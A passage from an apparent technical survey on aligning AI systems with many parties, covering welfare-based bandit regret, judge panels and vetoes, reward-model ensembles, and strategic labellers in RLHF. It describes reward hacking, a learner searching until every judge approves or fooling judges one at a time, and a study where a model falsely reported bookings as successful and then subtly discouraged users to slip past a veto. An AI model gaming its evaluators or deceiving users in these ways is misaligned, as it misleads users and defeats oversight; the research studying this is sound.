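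For the product, √T is 1,000 in every row. With N parties, the average loss in Nash welfare falls as T^(−1/N), so halving it takes 2^N times as many rounds, which is four times as many for two parties and 1,024 for ten.

The cause is that the geometric mean rises steeply near zero. If nine of ten parties have a utility of 1 and the tenth has u, the Nash welfare is u^(1/10). Raising u from zero to one in a million raises it from 0 to 0.25. The same increase from 0.5 would raise it by only about 0.0000002. A learner therefore has to distinguish a party that never approves from one that almost never does, which takes a very long time.

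The lower bound uses an example with K options and T rounds in which all parties but one are always satisfied. The last party approves of one hidden option with probability K/T and never approves of the others. With two options and a million rounds, that probability is two in a million. A learner that splits its choices evenly halves this party's chance of approval, so with ten parties the Nash welfare is 0.251 instead of 0.269. In over a third of runs, the last party never approves, so the learner can't identify the right option. If the learner switches to that option after the first approval, its expected regret is about 11,000. The expected regret is less than 1 if welfare is measured by the product of the approval probabilities instead.

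Zhang and colleagues prove that every algorithm has regret of order at least T^((N−1)/N) on some problem of this type once T is large enough. No algorithm can therefore improve the exponent, but the best dependence on K and N is still open. The lower bound contains a factor of 1/N³, so the figures in the table aren't forecasts.

In practice, a party that approves one time in a million is about as dissatisfied as one that never approves. A designer could add a small constant to every utility before computing Nash welfare. With ten parties and a constant of 0.01, the slope of Nash welfare in any one party's utility is at most about 6.3, so regret again grows at the √T rate, though with a larger constant factor. This changes the objective, but arguably only in distinctions that nobody cares about.

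### Learning from each party's comparisons

Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, also keep every party's value above zero. Their learner works with a fixed set of pairwise comparisons labelled by party, fits a separate reward function for each party and chooses a policy pessimistically. With n comparisons per party, the shortfall from the best deterministic policy is of order

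C* × √((r² + d r² ln d / M + ln(M/δ)) / n),

where M is the number of parties, d the number of features, and δ the chance of failure. C* measures how poorly the comparisons cover the best policy. The number r is small if the parties' preferences differ along only a few dimensions.

The same bound holds for the average, the minimum and Nash welfare. Adding parties can lower the bound, because they all provide information about the shared dimensions. For d = 24, r = 3 and δ = 0.1, going from 24 to 240 parties lowers the square root by about a third, if the terms have equal constants. Each new party must provide n comparisons, so the total number of labels grows tenfold.

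Comparisons between answers don't determine what constant to add to keep values above zero, and the choice can change which answer Nash welfare favours. Suppose one answer is worth 0.9 to one party and 0.2 to another, and a second answer is worth 0.5 to both. The products are 0.18 and 0.25, so Nash welfare favours the second answer. Adding 1 to all the values changes the products to 2.28 and 2.25, so it now favours the first. Zhong and colleagues fix this constant in advance and note that a different one may lead to a different policy. Adding the same constant to every party's values doesn't change which answer has the highest average or the highest minimum.

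The learner also has to know which party made each comparison. Suppose half the population ranks three answers A, B, C, the other half ranks them C, B, A, and each group values B half as much as its favourite. Every pair is tied in the pooled comparisons, so they don't identify B as the compromise. A learner that separates the comparisons by group can find B by maximising either the minimum welfare across the groups or Nash welfare.

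Zhong and colleagues tested this in simulations with 24 parties in three groups and between 150 and 3,000 comparisons per party, with some parties providing twice as many. Their method had a smaller shortfall in Nash welfare than fitting each party separately or pooling the labels. More data reduced the shortfall from separate fitting, but pooling still left a large one, even when every party had equal weight.

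### When welfare counts round by round

So far, Nash welfare and the product have applied to each party's expected utility. Zhang and colleagues also let an adversary choose new utilities each round. Welfare is then calculated separately for each round, and the learner's regret is its shortfall from the best fixed lottery in hindsight. If the learner sees only the utilities of the option it draws, no algorithm has sublinear regret for either objective.

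The proof for the product uses two parties, two options, and utilities that are always 0 or 1. In both of two possible worlds, each option gives the parties the four possible pairs of utilities equally often. The worlds differ in how the options' results coincide. In a complementary world, the options more often please opposite parties, so a lottery gives both of them something. In a matching world, they more often please the same party and leave the other with nothing. If the learner picks option 1 with probability p, the expected product is

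- 1/4 + p(1 − p)/16 in the complementary world;
- 1/4 − p(1 − p)/16 in the matching world.

An even mixture is best in the complementary world and a single option is best in the matching world. A learner that sees one option per round gets identical feedback in both. Whatever p it chooses, its losses in the two worlds add up to 1/64, so in one of them it loses at least 1/128 per round, or about 7,800 over a million rounds.

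For Nash welfare, the example needs only one party whose utility varies. The other party's utility is always 1, so the welfare in a round is the square root of the chance that the lottery satisfies the first party. The best lottery picks option 1 with probability 0.2 in one world and about 0.31 in the other, although each option satisfies the first party at the same rate in both worlds. Any learner loses at least about 0.0005 per round in one of the worlds.

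The adversary in these examples draws each round's utilities from a fixed distribution and doesn't react to the learner. The problem is hard because the objective is curved and calculated separately in each round, so it matters whether two options succeed in the same round or in different rounds. If the parties care about their average utility over many rounds, this doesn't matter and the earlier results apply.

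Sublinear regret becomes possible again if the learner sees every option's utilities after each round, as when a panel reviews all the candidate answers. The learner can then work out how every lottery would have done. Nash welfare is still steep near zero, but Zhang and colleagues handle this by updating the lottery with a penalty of −Σ ln p_i, where p_i is the probability of option i. With this penalty, the error from each update depends on the slope in each option's direction times that option's probability. Because the welfare function is concave and lies between 0 and 1, these products add up to at most 1, however steep the slopes are.

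The resulting regret is of order √(KT log T) and doesn't depend on the number of parties. The theorem covers any concave welfare function that never falls when a party gains, including the minimum and the average. It doesn't cover the product, which is not concave. For Nash welfare, regret is logarithmic in T if, in every round, at least one party is indifferent between the options.

### Parties that choose for themselves

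In the settings above, one learner decides for everyone. In Wang and Xu's (2026) *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Bandits*, each party chooses its own option and exchanges estimates with the neighbours it can reach that round. Each option has several kinds of reward, such as speed and accuracy, and each party weights them differently. A party that knows its neighbours' weights can calculate, without asking them, what its own result would have been worth to them.

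Wang and Xu report regret of order √T when an option counts as best if no other option is at least as good on every kind of reward and better on at least one. Regret rises to order T^(3/4) for a fairness objective, the product of the rewards, which they call Nash social welfare. They attribute the higher regret to the fairness requirement and describe it as unavoidable.

The evidence for this is weak. It includes no lower bound, and the explanation relies on a sum of p/√n over the rounds, where p is the probability of an option and n is the number of times the party has tried it. Zhang and colleagues show that a sum at least as large grows only as about √T after a suitable warm-up. The √T result also looks doubtful, because its proof depends on the margin eventually falling below half the gap between options, which never happens because the margin includes a constant larger than any possible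 gap.

Their simulations can't settle the matter. In the fairness test, which had four parties, five options and 1,500 rounds, the full algorithm did better than versions without communication or without the calculated rewards, but the run was too short to show much about the exponent.

### Finding the best option that passes every test

Sometimes a designer can test the options before using any of them. *Constrained Best Arm Identification with Tests for Feasibility* (Cai and Kandasamy, 2025) studies how to find the best-performing option that passes all of N tests. An option passes a test if its average score, such as its rate of harmful answers, is below 1/2. In each round, the learner picks an option and either measures its performance or runs one of the tests on it. The learner must find the right option with probability at least 1 − δ, in as few rounds as possible. The paper does not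 measure regret, because a trial of a bad option counts the same as any other.

One failed test is enough to exclude an option, but accepting an option requires it to pass them all. Leaving out constants, the costs are:

- 1/(highest score − 1/2)² to show that an option fails a test;
- the sum of 1/(score − 1/2)² over all the tests to show that it passes them;
- 1/gap² to show that it performs worse than the best passing option, where the gap is the difference in performance.

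The difficulty H adds up the effort needed to exclude each losing option, using whichever sufficient reason is easiest to establish, and the effort needed to confirm the winner. With Gaussian noise of variance 1, any algorithm needs at least 2H ln(1/(2.4δ)) measurements on average. One of Cai and Kandasamy's test problems shows how these measurements are distributed.

| Option | Performance | Test scores | What the learner must show | Cost |
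|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.65, 0.40, 0.40 | Fails a test | 44.4 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.30, 0.40, 0.40 | Passes every test and performs best | 226.2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.65, 0.40, 0.40 | Performs worse | 6.3 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.65, 0.40, 0.40 | Performs worse | 2.4 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 0.45, 0.45, 0.45 | Performs worse | 1.2 |

H is about 280, so for δ = 0.1 any algorithm needs at least about 800 measurements. Confirming that option 2 passes its three tests accounts for 80% of H.

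The learner doesn't know these numbers, so it has to find out as it goes which reason for rejecting each option takes the fewest measurements to establish. In each round, Cai and Kandasamy's algorithm measures the performance of two options that could still be the best performers. One has the highest average, and the other has the highest upper confidence bound among the rest. For each of the two that has not yet passed every test, the algorithm also runs the test with the highest average score plus margin, because a failure seems most likely there.

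The algorithm excludes an option once the lower confidence bound on any of its test scores is above 1/2, or once it clearly performs worse than another option that has passed every test. It stops when the only remaining candidate for best performer has passed every test, or when it has excluded every option. As δ goes to zero, the expected number of measurements matches the lower bound up to constants and logarithms. For larger δ, a gap remains because the lower bound doesn't include the measurements needed to find out which test an option fails.

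Cai and Kandasamy compared their algorithm with four others in simulations. The table gives the number of measurements each of the four took relative to theirs, averaged over ten runs.

| Method | Only the worst performer passes | Every option passes | Mixed problem above |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tests before performance | 0.58 | 3.13 | 4.00 |
| Performance before tests | 3.09 | 0.84 | 3.47 |
| Performance and all tests together | 1.77 | 1.98 | 2.78 |
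| Simple elimination | 1.81 | 4.75 | 4.06 |

A fixed order works well when it suits the problem. When only the worst performer passed, running all the tests first took 42% fewer measurements than the adaptive rule, a larger gap than the slight disadvantage Cai and Kandasamy describe. But the same fixed order took three or four times as many measurements in the other two problems. The adaptive rule is a better choice for a designer who doesn't know which kind of problem to expect.

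Another simulation used results from a trial of an arthritis drug, with limits of 50% on adverse events and 25% on infections. Only the 150 mg dose met both limits. The 75 mg dose was slightly more effective, at 46.9% compared with 46.5%, but 61.2% of the patients who took it had an adverse event. The formulas put the difficulty of showing that the 75 mg dose exceeds the limit at about 80, and the difficulty of telling the two doses apart by effectiveness at about 62,500. A method that compared performance first did so badly that Cai and Kandasamy left it out of the results.

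If each test represents one party's approval, the algorithm learns as it runs which party is most likely to refuse. But it compares only single options, so it can miss a lottery that every party would accept.

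## Whether several approvers are harder to fool than one

When every judge must approve an output, a bad one gets through only if it fools all of them. Suppose three judges each pass 10% of bad outputs. If their mistakes are independent, all three pass only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%, of bad outputs, which is 100 times fewer than one judge would pass alone.

Judges who learned from the same examples, or who all mistake confidence for knowledge, tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose 5% of bad outputs exploit a blind spot that all three judges share. If each judge still passes 10% overall, it must pass about 5.3% of the remaining bad outputs. Even if the mistakes on those are independent, all three judges pass

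0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 5.01%

of bad outputs. That is 50 times as many as with fully independent errors, although each judge's individual record is the same.

The table extends this to other numbers of judges. The last column assumes each judge also wrongly rejects 10% of good outputs, independently of the others.

| Judges who must all approve | Bad outputs passed, independent errors | Bad outputs passed, shared blind spot | Good outputs blocked |
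|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% | 19% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% | 27% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.0% | 41% |

With the blind spot, the second judge provides nearly all the extra protection. Further judges mostly block good outputs.

### Why checking judges in pairs is not enough

Measuring how often each pair of judges makes the same mistake may not reveal how often a bad output gets past all of them. Suppose each of three judges passes 10% of bad outputs, and each pair jointly passes 5%. If every pair passes the same 5%, all three judges pass that 5%, but if each pair passes a separate 5%, no bad output gets past all three.

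Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that pairwise correlations cannot determine how often all members of a group of three or more fail together. In the paper's test of 67 language models on 330 mathematics problems, every model was wrong on 17 problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted only 2.1%. Its predictions were accurate for pairs of models but fell further short as the group grew. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.7 to 3.4 times the predicted rate.

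The format of the questions also mattered. When Chen gave models 79 science questions as multiple choice, there was essentially no question that every model got wrong. Without the answer options, all the models failed on the same 10 questions. Guessing probably explains much of this difference, since 50 models guessing at random among four options would have less than a one in a million chance of all missing a given question. A judge who votes yes or no can also be right by luck, so a panel of uncertain judges may stop more bad outputs than a panel of judges who are all confidently wrong. However, these models were answering questions rather than judging answers, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

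A designer can estimate the joint rate directly by showing all the judges the same known-bad outputs and counting how many they all pass. If all the judges would pass the same 5% of bad outputs, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of containing at least one of them. Confirming a rate as low as 0.1% takes about 3,000 bad outputs, none of which passes every judge. The result holds only for outputs like those in the sample, and a learner that optimises for approval may produce different ones.

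### What a veto costs

If any judge can veto an output, three judges who each wrongly reject 10% of good outputs will together block 27% of them when their errors are independent, but only 10% when they all reject the same ones. Shared errors mean that the veto blocks fewer good outputs but also catches fewer bad ones. In the extreme case, where the judges make all the same errors, three judges are equivalent to one.

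More lenient judges would block fewer good outputs. To block no more than 10% of good outputs in total, each of the three judges could wrongly reject only about 3.5% of them. But more lenient judges will usually pass more bad outputs too.

Requiring two approvals out of three blocks only 2.8% of good outputs. If errors are independent, this rule passes 2.8% of bad outputs, compared with 0.1% under unanimity. With the shared blind spot, it passes 5.8%, compared with 5.0%, so unanimity blocks nearly ten times as many good outputs for a small gain in safety. A veto is therefore most justified when the judges' errors differ and a wrong approval does far more harm than a wrong refusal.

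### Searching until something passes

Even a joint pass rate of 0.1% offers limited protection against a learner that can try many outputs. If it tries 1,000 bad outputs, each with an independent 0.1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%.

With a joint pass rate of 5%, the learner has a better than even chance of winning every judge's approval at least once in 14 tries. Each additional judge makes the search about ten times as long if the judges' errors are independent, but hardly any longer if the judges share the same blind spot.

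How hard it is to fool several judges also depends on what feedback the learner sees. Suppose an output has three parts, each judge examines a different part, and each new version of a part has a 10% chance of fooling its judge. A learner that sees only whether everyone approved needs about 1,000 tries on average to fool all three. If it sees each judge's vote, it can keep the parts that passed and change only the others, which takes about 18 tries. Separate votes help a learner serve a dissatisfied party, but they also make it much easier to fool the judges one at a time.

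### Taking the lowest score from several reward models

In 2023, two groups tested whether using several reward models could prevent overoptimisation, where the score keeps rising while the true value falls. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, followed the design of Gao and colleagues, in which a large "gold" reward model provides the labels and defines the true value. They trained five small reward models from the same pretrained model on the same labels. The five differed only in their random seeds, which set the initial values of the output layer and the order of the training data. In some tests, they also made 25% of the labels wrong to imitate disagreement among annotators.

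They combined the five scores in three ways: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Using the lowest score works much like a veto, because one low score is enough to make an answer's combined score low.

With best-of-n sampling, neither the lowest score nor the penalised average led to overoptimisation, even with 12,500 answers per question. The plain average led to overoptimisation when labels were noisy. Compared with a single reward model, the ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones.

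In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Combining them with a small Kullback–Leibler penalty of 0.01 prevented it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered performance.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) reached a less hopeful conclusion. The researchers pretrained a language model five times with different seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times as a reward model. This gave 25 reward models for each task at each of three model sizes. Two of the tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant, used human preferences. The third was writing summaries that are faithful to their source.

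The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out data from the same source as their training data. But when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 summaries or assistant answers, they chose different ones more than half the time. These differences make an ensemble useful. For the largest models on the Reddit task, the researchers measured how often a larger reward model scored the chosen summary higher than one from the original model.

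| Reward used to choose among summaries | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One reward model (average of individual results) | 85.3% |
| Average of five, same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Average of five, different pretraining | 90% |

Taking the lowest score generally did worse than the other ways of combining scores, though cautious rules did slightly better than averaging them for smaller models on this task.

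Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for errors that all the reward models shared. In the human preference data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected assistant answers contained lists. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about 50% of the assistant's answers did. The summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and the models trained for faithfulness left out numbers. Every reward model in the ensemble gave these changes higher scores, so taking the lowest score would not have prevented them.

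The labels are a better explanation than diversity for why the first study was more optimistic. Diversity cannot explain it, because the first study's five models shared their pretraining, and the second study found that kind of ensemble less effective. In the first study, the gold model defined the true value, so copying its preferences could not count as an error. Small reward models and randomly wrong labels also produce many errors that differ from model to model, which are the kind an ensemble can remove. This fits the larger gains Coste and colleagues found with noisy labels.

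Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels and inspected the outputs for particular faults. They also found more reward hacking when they replaced their usual evaluator with a language model that had not been trained on the same preferences. An evaluator trained on the same data as the reward models may make the same errors.

Both studies used ensembles of reward models with at most 3 billion parameters, so the size of their gains is a poor guide to current systems. The difference between individual and shared errors still matters.

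### A bound for averaged scores

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse how much shared error remains when a system averages its judges' scores. Suppose the errors of J judges each have variance σ², and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ. The variance of the average error is then

v = σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

v falls towards zero as J grows if the judges' errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, v stays above σ²/2, so even 100 judges reduce v slightly less than two independent ones would.

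To see what a search can exploit, suppose the system draws K outputs and picks the one with the highest average score. If the errors have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v, the expected amount by which the score overstates that output's true value is at most

√(2v ln K),

plus any constant amount by which the judges overrate every answer to the question. The expected loss compared with the best of the K outputs is at most twice the square root. For K = 32 and σ = 1, the square root is 2.6 for one judge, 2.1 for four judges with a correlation of 0.5, and 1.3 for four independent judges. However many judges the designer adds at that correlation, it stays above 1.8.

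The assumption about tails matters because judges may be accurate on nearly all outputs but far too generous on a few, and a search is likely to find those few. Afrin and Shihab warn that a covariance gives no guarantee about such extremes. They extend the bound to searches that react to earlier scores, but only if the errors still satisfy the same tail assumption given everything the search has seen. Repeated training against the same judges can violate this condition.

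They also prove that the judges' scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the judges share. If every judge overrates an output by 2, the scores are the same as if the output were better by 2. The differences between the judges' scores don't change, so agreement among them is no evidence that they are right. Detecting the error requires something outside the panel, such as a program that checks the answer.

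This last result also applies to a veto, since a shared error raises the lowest score by as much as it raises the average. The bound on overstatement holds for a veto too, because the lowest score cannot exceed the average. But the bound on the loss does not hold, because the lowest score may badly underrate the best output, which is the same problem as a wrong refusal.

In tests with real reward models, correlation removed most of the benefit of averaging, so a panel of four was worth only about 1.5 independent judges. In another test, a small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems, and at least one answer was correct for about 37% of the problems. A system using five reward models chose a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems when it averaged their scores, and for 10.8% when it used each answer's lowest score. This difference is well within chance,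 so the test gives no reason to prefer either rule.

Afrin and Shihab also tried to use measured data to certify a limit on the error. With 80 pairs of answers, the certified limit was no better than the one already implied by the range of the scores. They estimate that certifying a useful limit would require about 100,000 pairs.

A pilot tested whether disagreement among judges is a good guide to exploration. One model trained on the questions where the judges disagreed most, and another trained on random questions. Over three repetitions, a separate judge scored the first model 0.023 higher on average, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.023 to 0.069. The pilot is too small to show whether the method helps. Even if it does, disagreement can reveal only errors that the judges don't share.

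### Letting outside judges veto users' approval

Williams and colleagues tested a veto on models trained on simulated users' approval. Before each round of training, an outside judge could remove conversations it considered harmful, even if the user had approved of them. The judge was another language model, GPT-4o-mini, standing in for human annotators. A flattered user and an outside observer should make different mistakes, so this looks like a favourable case for requiring both to approve.

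The researchers tried four versions of the veto. In the first, the judge answered a general question about whether the conversation was harmful. In the second, it also had a list of written principles. In the third, it rated harm from 1 to 5, and conversations rated above 2 were removed. The fourth used the general question but kept the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. The vetoes often reduced harmful behaviour, but none was clearly best, and combining features from different versions did not reliably combine their benefits.

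In the booking setting, the veto stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. Instead, the model learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by questioning whether they should travel in the current weather. The judge often failed to recognise this as harmful. Discouraging remarks can look like ordinary advice, which makes them harder to object to than false claims.

In the therapy and political settings, the judge removed most of the openly harmful conversations, which were a large share of the total. The model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that remained. The judge's veto applied only to the training data. A judge that also checked each answer before the user saw it could have blocked openly harmful answers, though probably not the subtle discouragement.

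A model can often infer a user's weaknesses from the conversation, but it usually has no information about the outside annotator who will judge its answer. Williams and colleagues therefore expect it to exploit only weaknesses that are common among annotators. Drawing the approvers at random from a large pool would preserve this advantage over user feedback, but it would not protect against a weakness that most of the pool shares.

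## Approvers who answer strategically

An approver who understands a system may choose the answer that moves it most toward the result they want. Suppose ten ratings of an answer average 4 out of 10, and the next user thinks it deserves 6. An honest 6 raises the average to about 4.2, but a 10 raises it to about 4.5, closer to the 6 the user wants. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats annotators as strategic once they understand how the system combines their answers. Unlike the adversaries discussed earlier, these people change only their own answers, and they may only want a system that suits them.

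### How a veto rewards exaggeration

Suppose two parties must agree on how often a system uses each of two options, and each party wants its own favourite used as much as possible. Party 1 needs its favourite to have a share of at least 0.4, and party 2 needs at least 0.3 for its own. Any share between 0.4 and 0.7 for party 1's favourite satisfies both. The designer asks each party for its minimum and picks the middle of the resulting range.

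| Party 1's claim | Party 2's claim | Acceptable shares for party 1's favourite | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (honest) | 0.3 (honest) | 0.4 to 0.7 | 0.55 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 (honest) | 0.7 only | 0.7 |
| 0.4 (honest) | 0.6 | 0.4 only | 0.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | none | no agreement |

Each party gains by exaggerating if the other is honest. If both exaggerate, they find no agreement, although many exist.

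The deterministic algorithm of Choo and colleagues, which searches for a lottery that everyone accepts, has the same weakness. If party 1's favourite option comes first in the algorithm's list, the algorithm gives it the largest share that party 2 allows. Party 2 needs only 0.3 and gets exactly that if it answers honestly, but it gets 0.6 if it answers as though it needed 0.6. If both parties exaggerate, the algorithm produces a false proof that no agreement is possible, and the designer may start replacing options that were in fact acceptable.

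A rule is strategyproof if no party can gain by misreporting its preferences, whatever the other parties report. A yes/no vote on a single proposal is strategyproof if a refusal always leads to the same fallback, because each party only has to compare the two. But a single proposal misses many agreements. Equal shares would pass in this example, but they would fail if party 1 needed 0.6, even though giving party 1 a share from 0.6 to 0.7 would still work. A learner that answers each refusal with a new proposal can find these agreements, but it gives the parties a reason to refuse proposals they would otherwise accept.

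### How one labeller can mislead a training method

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study labellers who compare answers and care about the resulting policy. A labeller lies by answering as someone with different preferences would. Each labeller values an answer as a weighted sum of its features, as in the linear model described earlier.

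In one of their examples, answer a scores 0.5 on each of two features, say brevity and politeness, while answer b scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on politeness. Labeller 1 cares only about brevity and labeller 2 only about politeness. A method by Zhong and colleagues that maximises average welfare picks a, which averages 0.5, over b, which averages 0.375.

Now suppose labeller 1 pretends to dislike politeness as much as they like brevity. Their reported utility for answer a is then zero, and the reported averages are 0.25 for a and 0.375 for b. The method picks b, which raises labeller 1's true utility from 0.5 to 0.75 and cuts labeller 2's from 0.5 to zero.

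The same lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the utility of the worst-off labeller. Suppose labeller 2 gives both features a weight of 0.5, so that a is worth 0.5 to both labellers. If labeller 1 pretends that a is worthless to them, they appear to be the worst off, and the method switches to b. Labeller 1's utility again rises to 0.75, and labeller 2's falls to 0.375. If the method could mix the two answers, it would pick b 57% of the time, and labeller 1 would still gain.

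One strategic labeller can also make the average-welfare method almost arbitrarily bad. Suppose ten labellers value answer a at about 1 and answer b at 0, while an eleventh values a at 0 and b at 0.01. Answer b also scores highly on a third feature that no one cares about. The method accepts weights of up to 10, and the eleventh labeller claims a weight of 10 on this feature. Answer b then appears slightly better in total, so the method picks it, and total welfare falls from about 10 to 0.01.

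Giving every labeller's weights the same overall length would prevent this extreme loss, but it would not make the method strategyproof. In the first example, b would still win after labeller 1's lie, with a reported average of 0.27 against 0.25.

### Why honesty can cost all but 1/k of the welfare

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, with k labellers, every strategyproof method in some cases achieves at most about 1/k of the best possible welfare, even with unlimited labels.

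The proof turns a training method into a voting rule. Each candidate in an election becomes an option with a feature of its own. Each voter's ranking becomes a set of values, with 1 for the favourite, slightly less than 1 for the second choice and almost 0 for the rest. If no labeller can gain by lying to the training method, then no voter can gain by lying under the voting rule.

For a method that always picks a single option, the proof then applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. According to this theorem, a strategyproof voting rule either lets one fixed voter decide or can produce at most two outcomes. Either kind of rule can do badly. If one labeller decides, their favourite may be nearly worthless to everyone else, even though all k labellers value another option at almost 1. If only two outcomes are possible, both may be nearly worthless to all the labellers.

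Methods that randomise require a separate theorem, and the appendix uses a version for lotteries, under which a strategyproof rule is a random mixture of the two kinds above. It cites a 1978 paper by Allan Gibbard for this, rather than his better-known 1977 theorem on voting with chance. Such a mixture can produce much less welfare than the best option. Suppose ten labellers each have a different favourite that is worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the others, and all ten value the same second choice at 0.99. If the system picks a random labeller's favourite, total welfare is about 1, whereas the shared second choice would give 9.9.

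This step of the proof seems to have a gap. The lottery theorem covers rules that no voter can manipulate under any set of values that fits their ranking, but the proof gives each ranking only one set of values. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) notes that describing all strategyproof rules for parties who judge lotteries by expected utility is a long-standing open problem. The 1/k limit is therefore better supported for methods that always pick one option than for methods that randomise.

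### A median instead of an average

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the impossibility by restricting the problem. Their pessimistic median algorithm works as follows:

1. It fits each labeller's weights separately and builds a confidence set around them.
2. For every combination of weights in these sets, it takes the median weight on each feature.
3. It scores each policy by the least favourable of these medians and picks the policy with the highest score.

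A median is harder to move than an average. If a labeller's true weight on brevity is above the median, claiming a weight of 100 instead of 1 does not change the median.

The main assumption is that policies can set the average level of each feature independently of the others. The best policy then raises a feature as far as possible if its median weight is positive and lowers it as far as possible if the median is negative. A labeller who likes brevity has nothing to gain from exaggerating when the median weight on brevity is positive. When the median is negative, this labeller's weight is already positive, so exaggerating it doesn't change the median's sign. The assumption excludes the example with answers a and b, where the system could increase brevity only by giving up politeness. It also excludes the elections in the impossibility proof, where a larger share for one option leaves less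 for the rest.

The algorithm would be strategyproof if it had the exact reported weights, but it estimates them from n comparisons per labeller, and an estimation error may change the sign of a median. A labeller can therefore gain by lying, but only by an amount of order κ√(d/n), where d is the number of features and κ measures how poorly the labeller's comparisons cover the possible policies. κ must account for every policy that a lie might produce, whereas ordinary guarantees for a fixed dataset depend only on how well the data cover the best policy.

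When labellers are honest, the shortfall in average welfare is of order

√(d/k) + k√(d/n),

leaving out logarithms and a coverage factor in the second term. With five features and 100 labellers, the first term is about 0.22. Reducing the second to 0.1 would take five million comparisons from each labeller, so the bound says little about realistic amounts of data.

The first term also relies on the median approaching the average as the number of labellers grows. This is true if opinions are spread symmetrically, but it can fail when a minority cares much more than the majority. Suppose 60% of labellers mildly dislike emoji, with a weight of −0.1, and 40% love them, with a weight of 1. The average weight is 0.34 but the median is −0.1, so the algorithm removes emoji and average welfare suffers, even with more labellers.

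### Voting on one question at a time

Wojtowicz and colleagues avoid the impossibility in a similar way. In their model, people vote separately on each question the system faces, and each question has two possible answers. Voting for the answer you like less can't help you when there are only two, so the voting rule is strategyproof. This holds for majority voting and for random dictatorship, in which the system follows the choice of a person drawn at random.

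The drawback is again that votes don't reflect how much people care. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that random dictatorship can lose almost all achievable welfare if a small group strongly wants something that most people mildly oppose. The loss was limited in their four datasets, which covered kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers.

They also show that ordinary RLHF with pooled labels becomes strategyproof in the limit where every labeller always picks the answer they prefer, provided the training questions match the later ones. With noisier labels, labellers can exaggerate their preferences. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone who prefers an answer by 0.2 would pick it 55% of the time, but can make that preference look much stronger by picking it every time.

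This result depends on each question having only two answers. If the system picks the best of several answers, pooled comparisons can act like a Borda count, which ranks options by how often they beat the others. Suppose three annotators rank the answers A, B, C and four rank them B, A, C. With two points for first place and one for second, B wins by 11 to 10. If two of A's supporters falsely rank B last, A wins by 10 to 9.

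### When an answer also steers exploration

Kleine Buening and colleagues' algorithm is offline, meaning the designer fixes all the comparisons in advance. When a learner explores, each answer also affects which options it tries next. A false refusal can therefore keep the learner from collecting the evidence that would correct it.

Suppose UCB's only feedback is whether every party approved. If all parties are honest, they unanimously approve 70% of option A's answers and 50% of option B's. One party gains 1 from each approved A answer and 2 from each approved B answer. If this party is honest, UCB mostly chooses A, and the party gains at most about 7,600 over 10,000 rounds. If it rejects every A answer, UCB chooses A at most about 299 times on average, so the party gains at least about 9,700.

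A party with a veto can spoil the better option, as the adversary did, without tampering with anyone else's feedback. Feng and colleagues' proof that UCB is robust to self-promotion assumes that nobody can lower the feedback on the best option, but a veto gives every party that power.

One defence is to explore on a fixed schedule that answers can't influence, and then choose with a strategyproof rule. Research on auctions suggests how this might affect regret. In *Characterizing Truthful Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanisms* (2008), advertisers bid while the seller learns how often people click on each advert. A mechanism with a separate exploration phase keeps bids truthful and has regret of order T^(2/3), ignoring logarithms, which matches the paper's lower bound. Over a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000, compared with 1,000 for √T. *A Dominant Strategy Truthful, Deterministic Multi-Armed Bandit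 Mechanism with Logarithmic Regret* (2017) combines truthful bidding with a version of UCB.

These results don't carry over directly to joint approval, because the bidders are the options and payments keep them honest. *Strategic Multi-Armed Bandit Problems Under Debt-Free Reporting* (Ben Yahmed, Calauzènes and Perchet, 2025), in which options may hide part of their rewards, differs from joint approval in the same way. There appears to be no published regret bound for optimistic exploration when strategic parties must all approve.

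A designer could also pay for honest labels. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes peer-prediction schemes, in which payments can encourage people to give honest opinions even when no correct answer is immediately available. But Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical.

### Rewarding accuracy with influence

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, use influence as the reward instead of money. In each round, labellers report how likely one answer is to be better than another, and the system combines their reports in a weighted average. It later observes which answer customers really preferred and multiplies each labeller's weight by

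1 − α × (average squared error of their reports),

where α sets the size of the adjustment. A labeller who is 70% sure has an expected squared error of 0.21 if they report 0.7 and 0.30 if they report 1. Honest reports therefore preserve the most weight. The regret compared with the most accurate labeller is of order √T.

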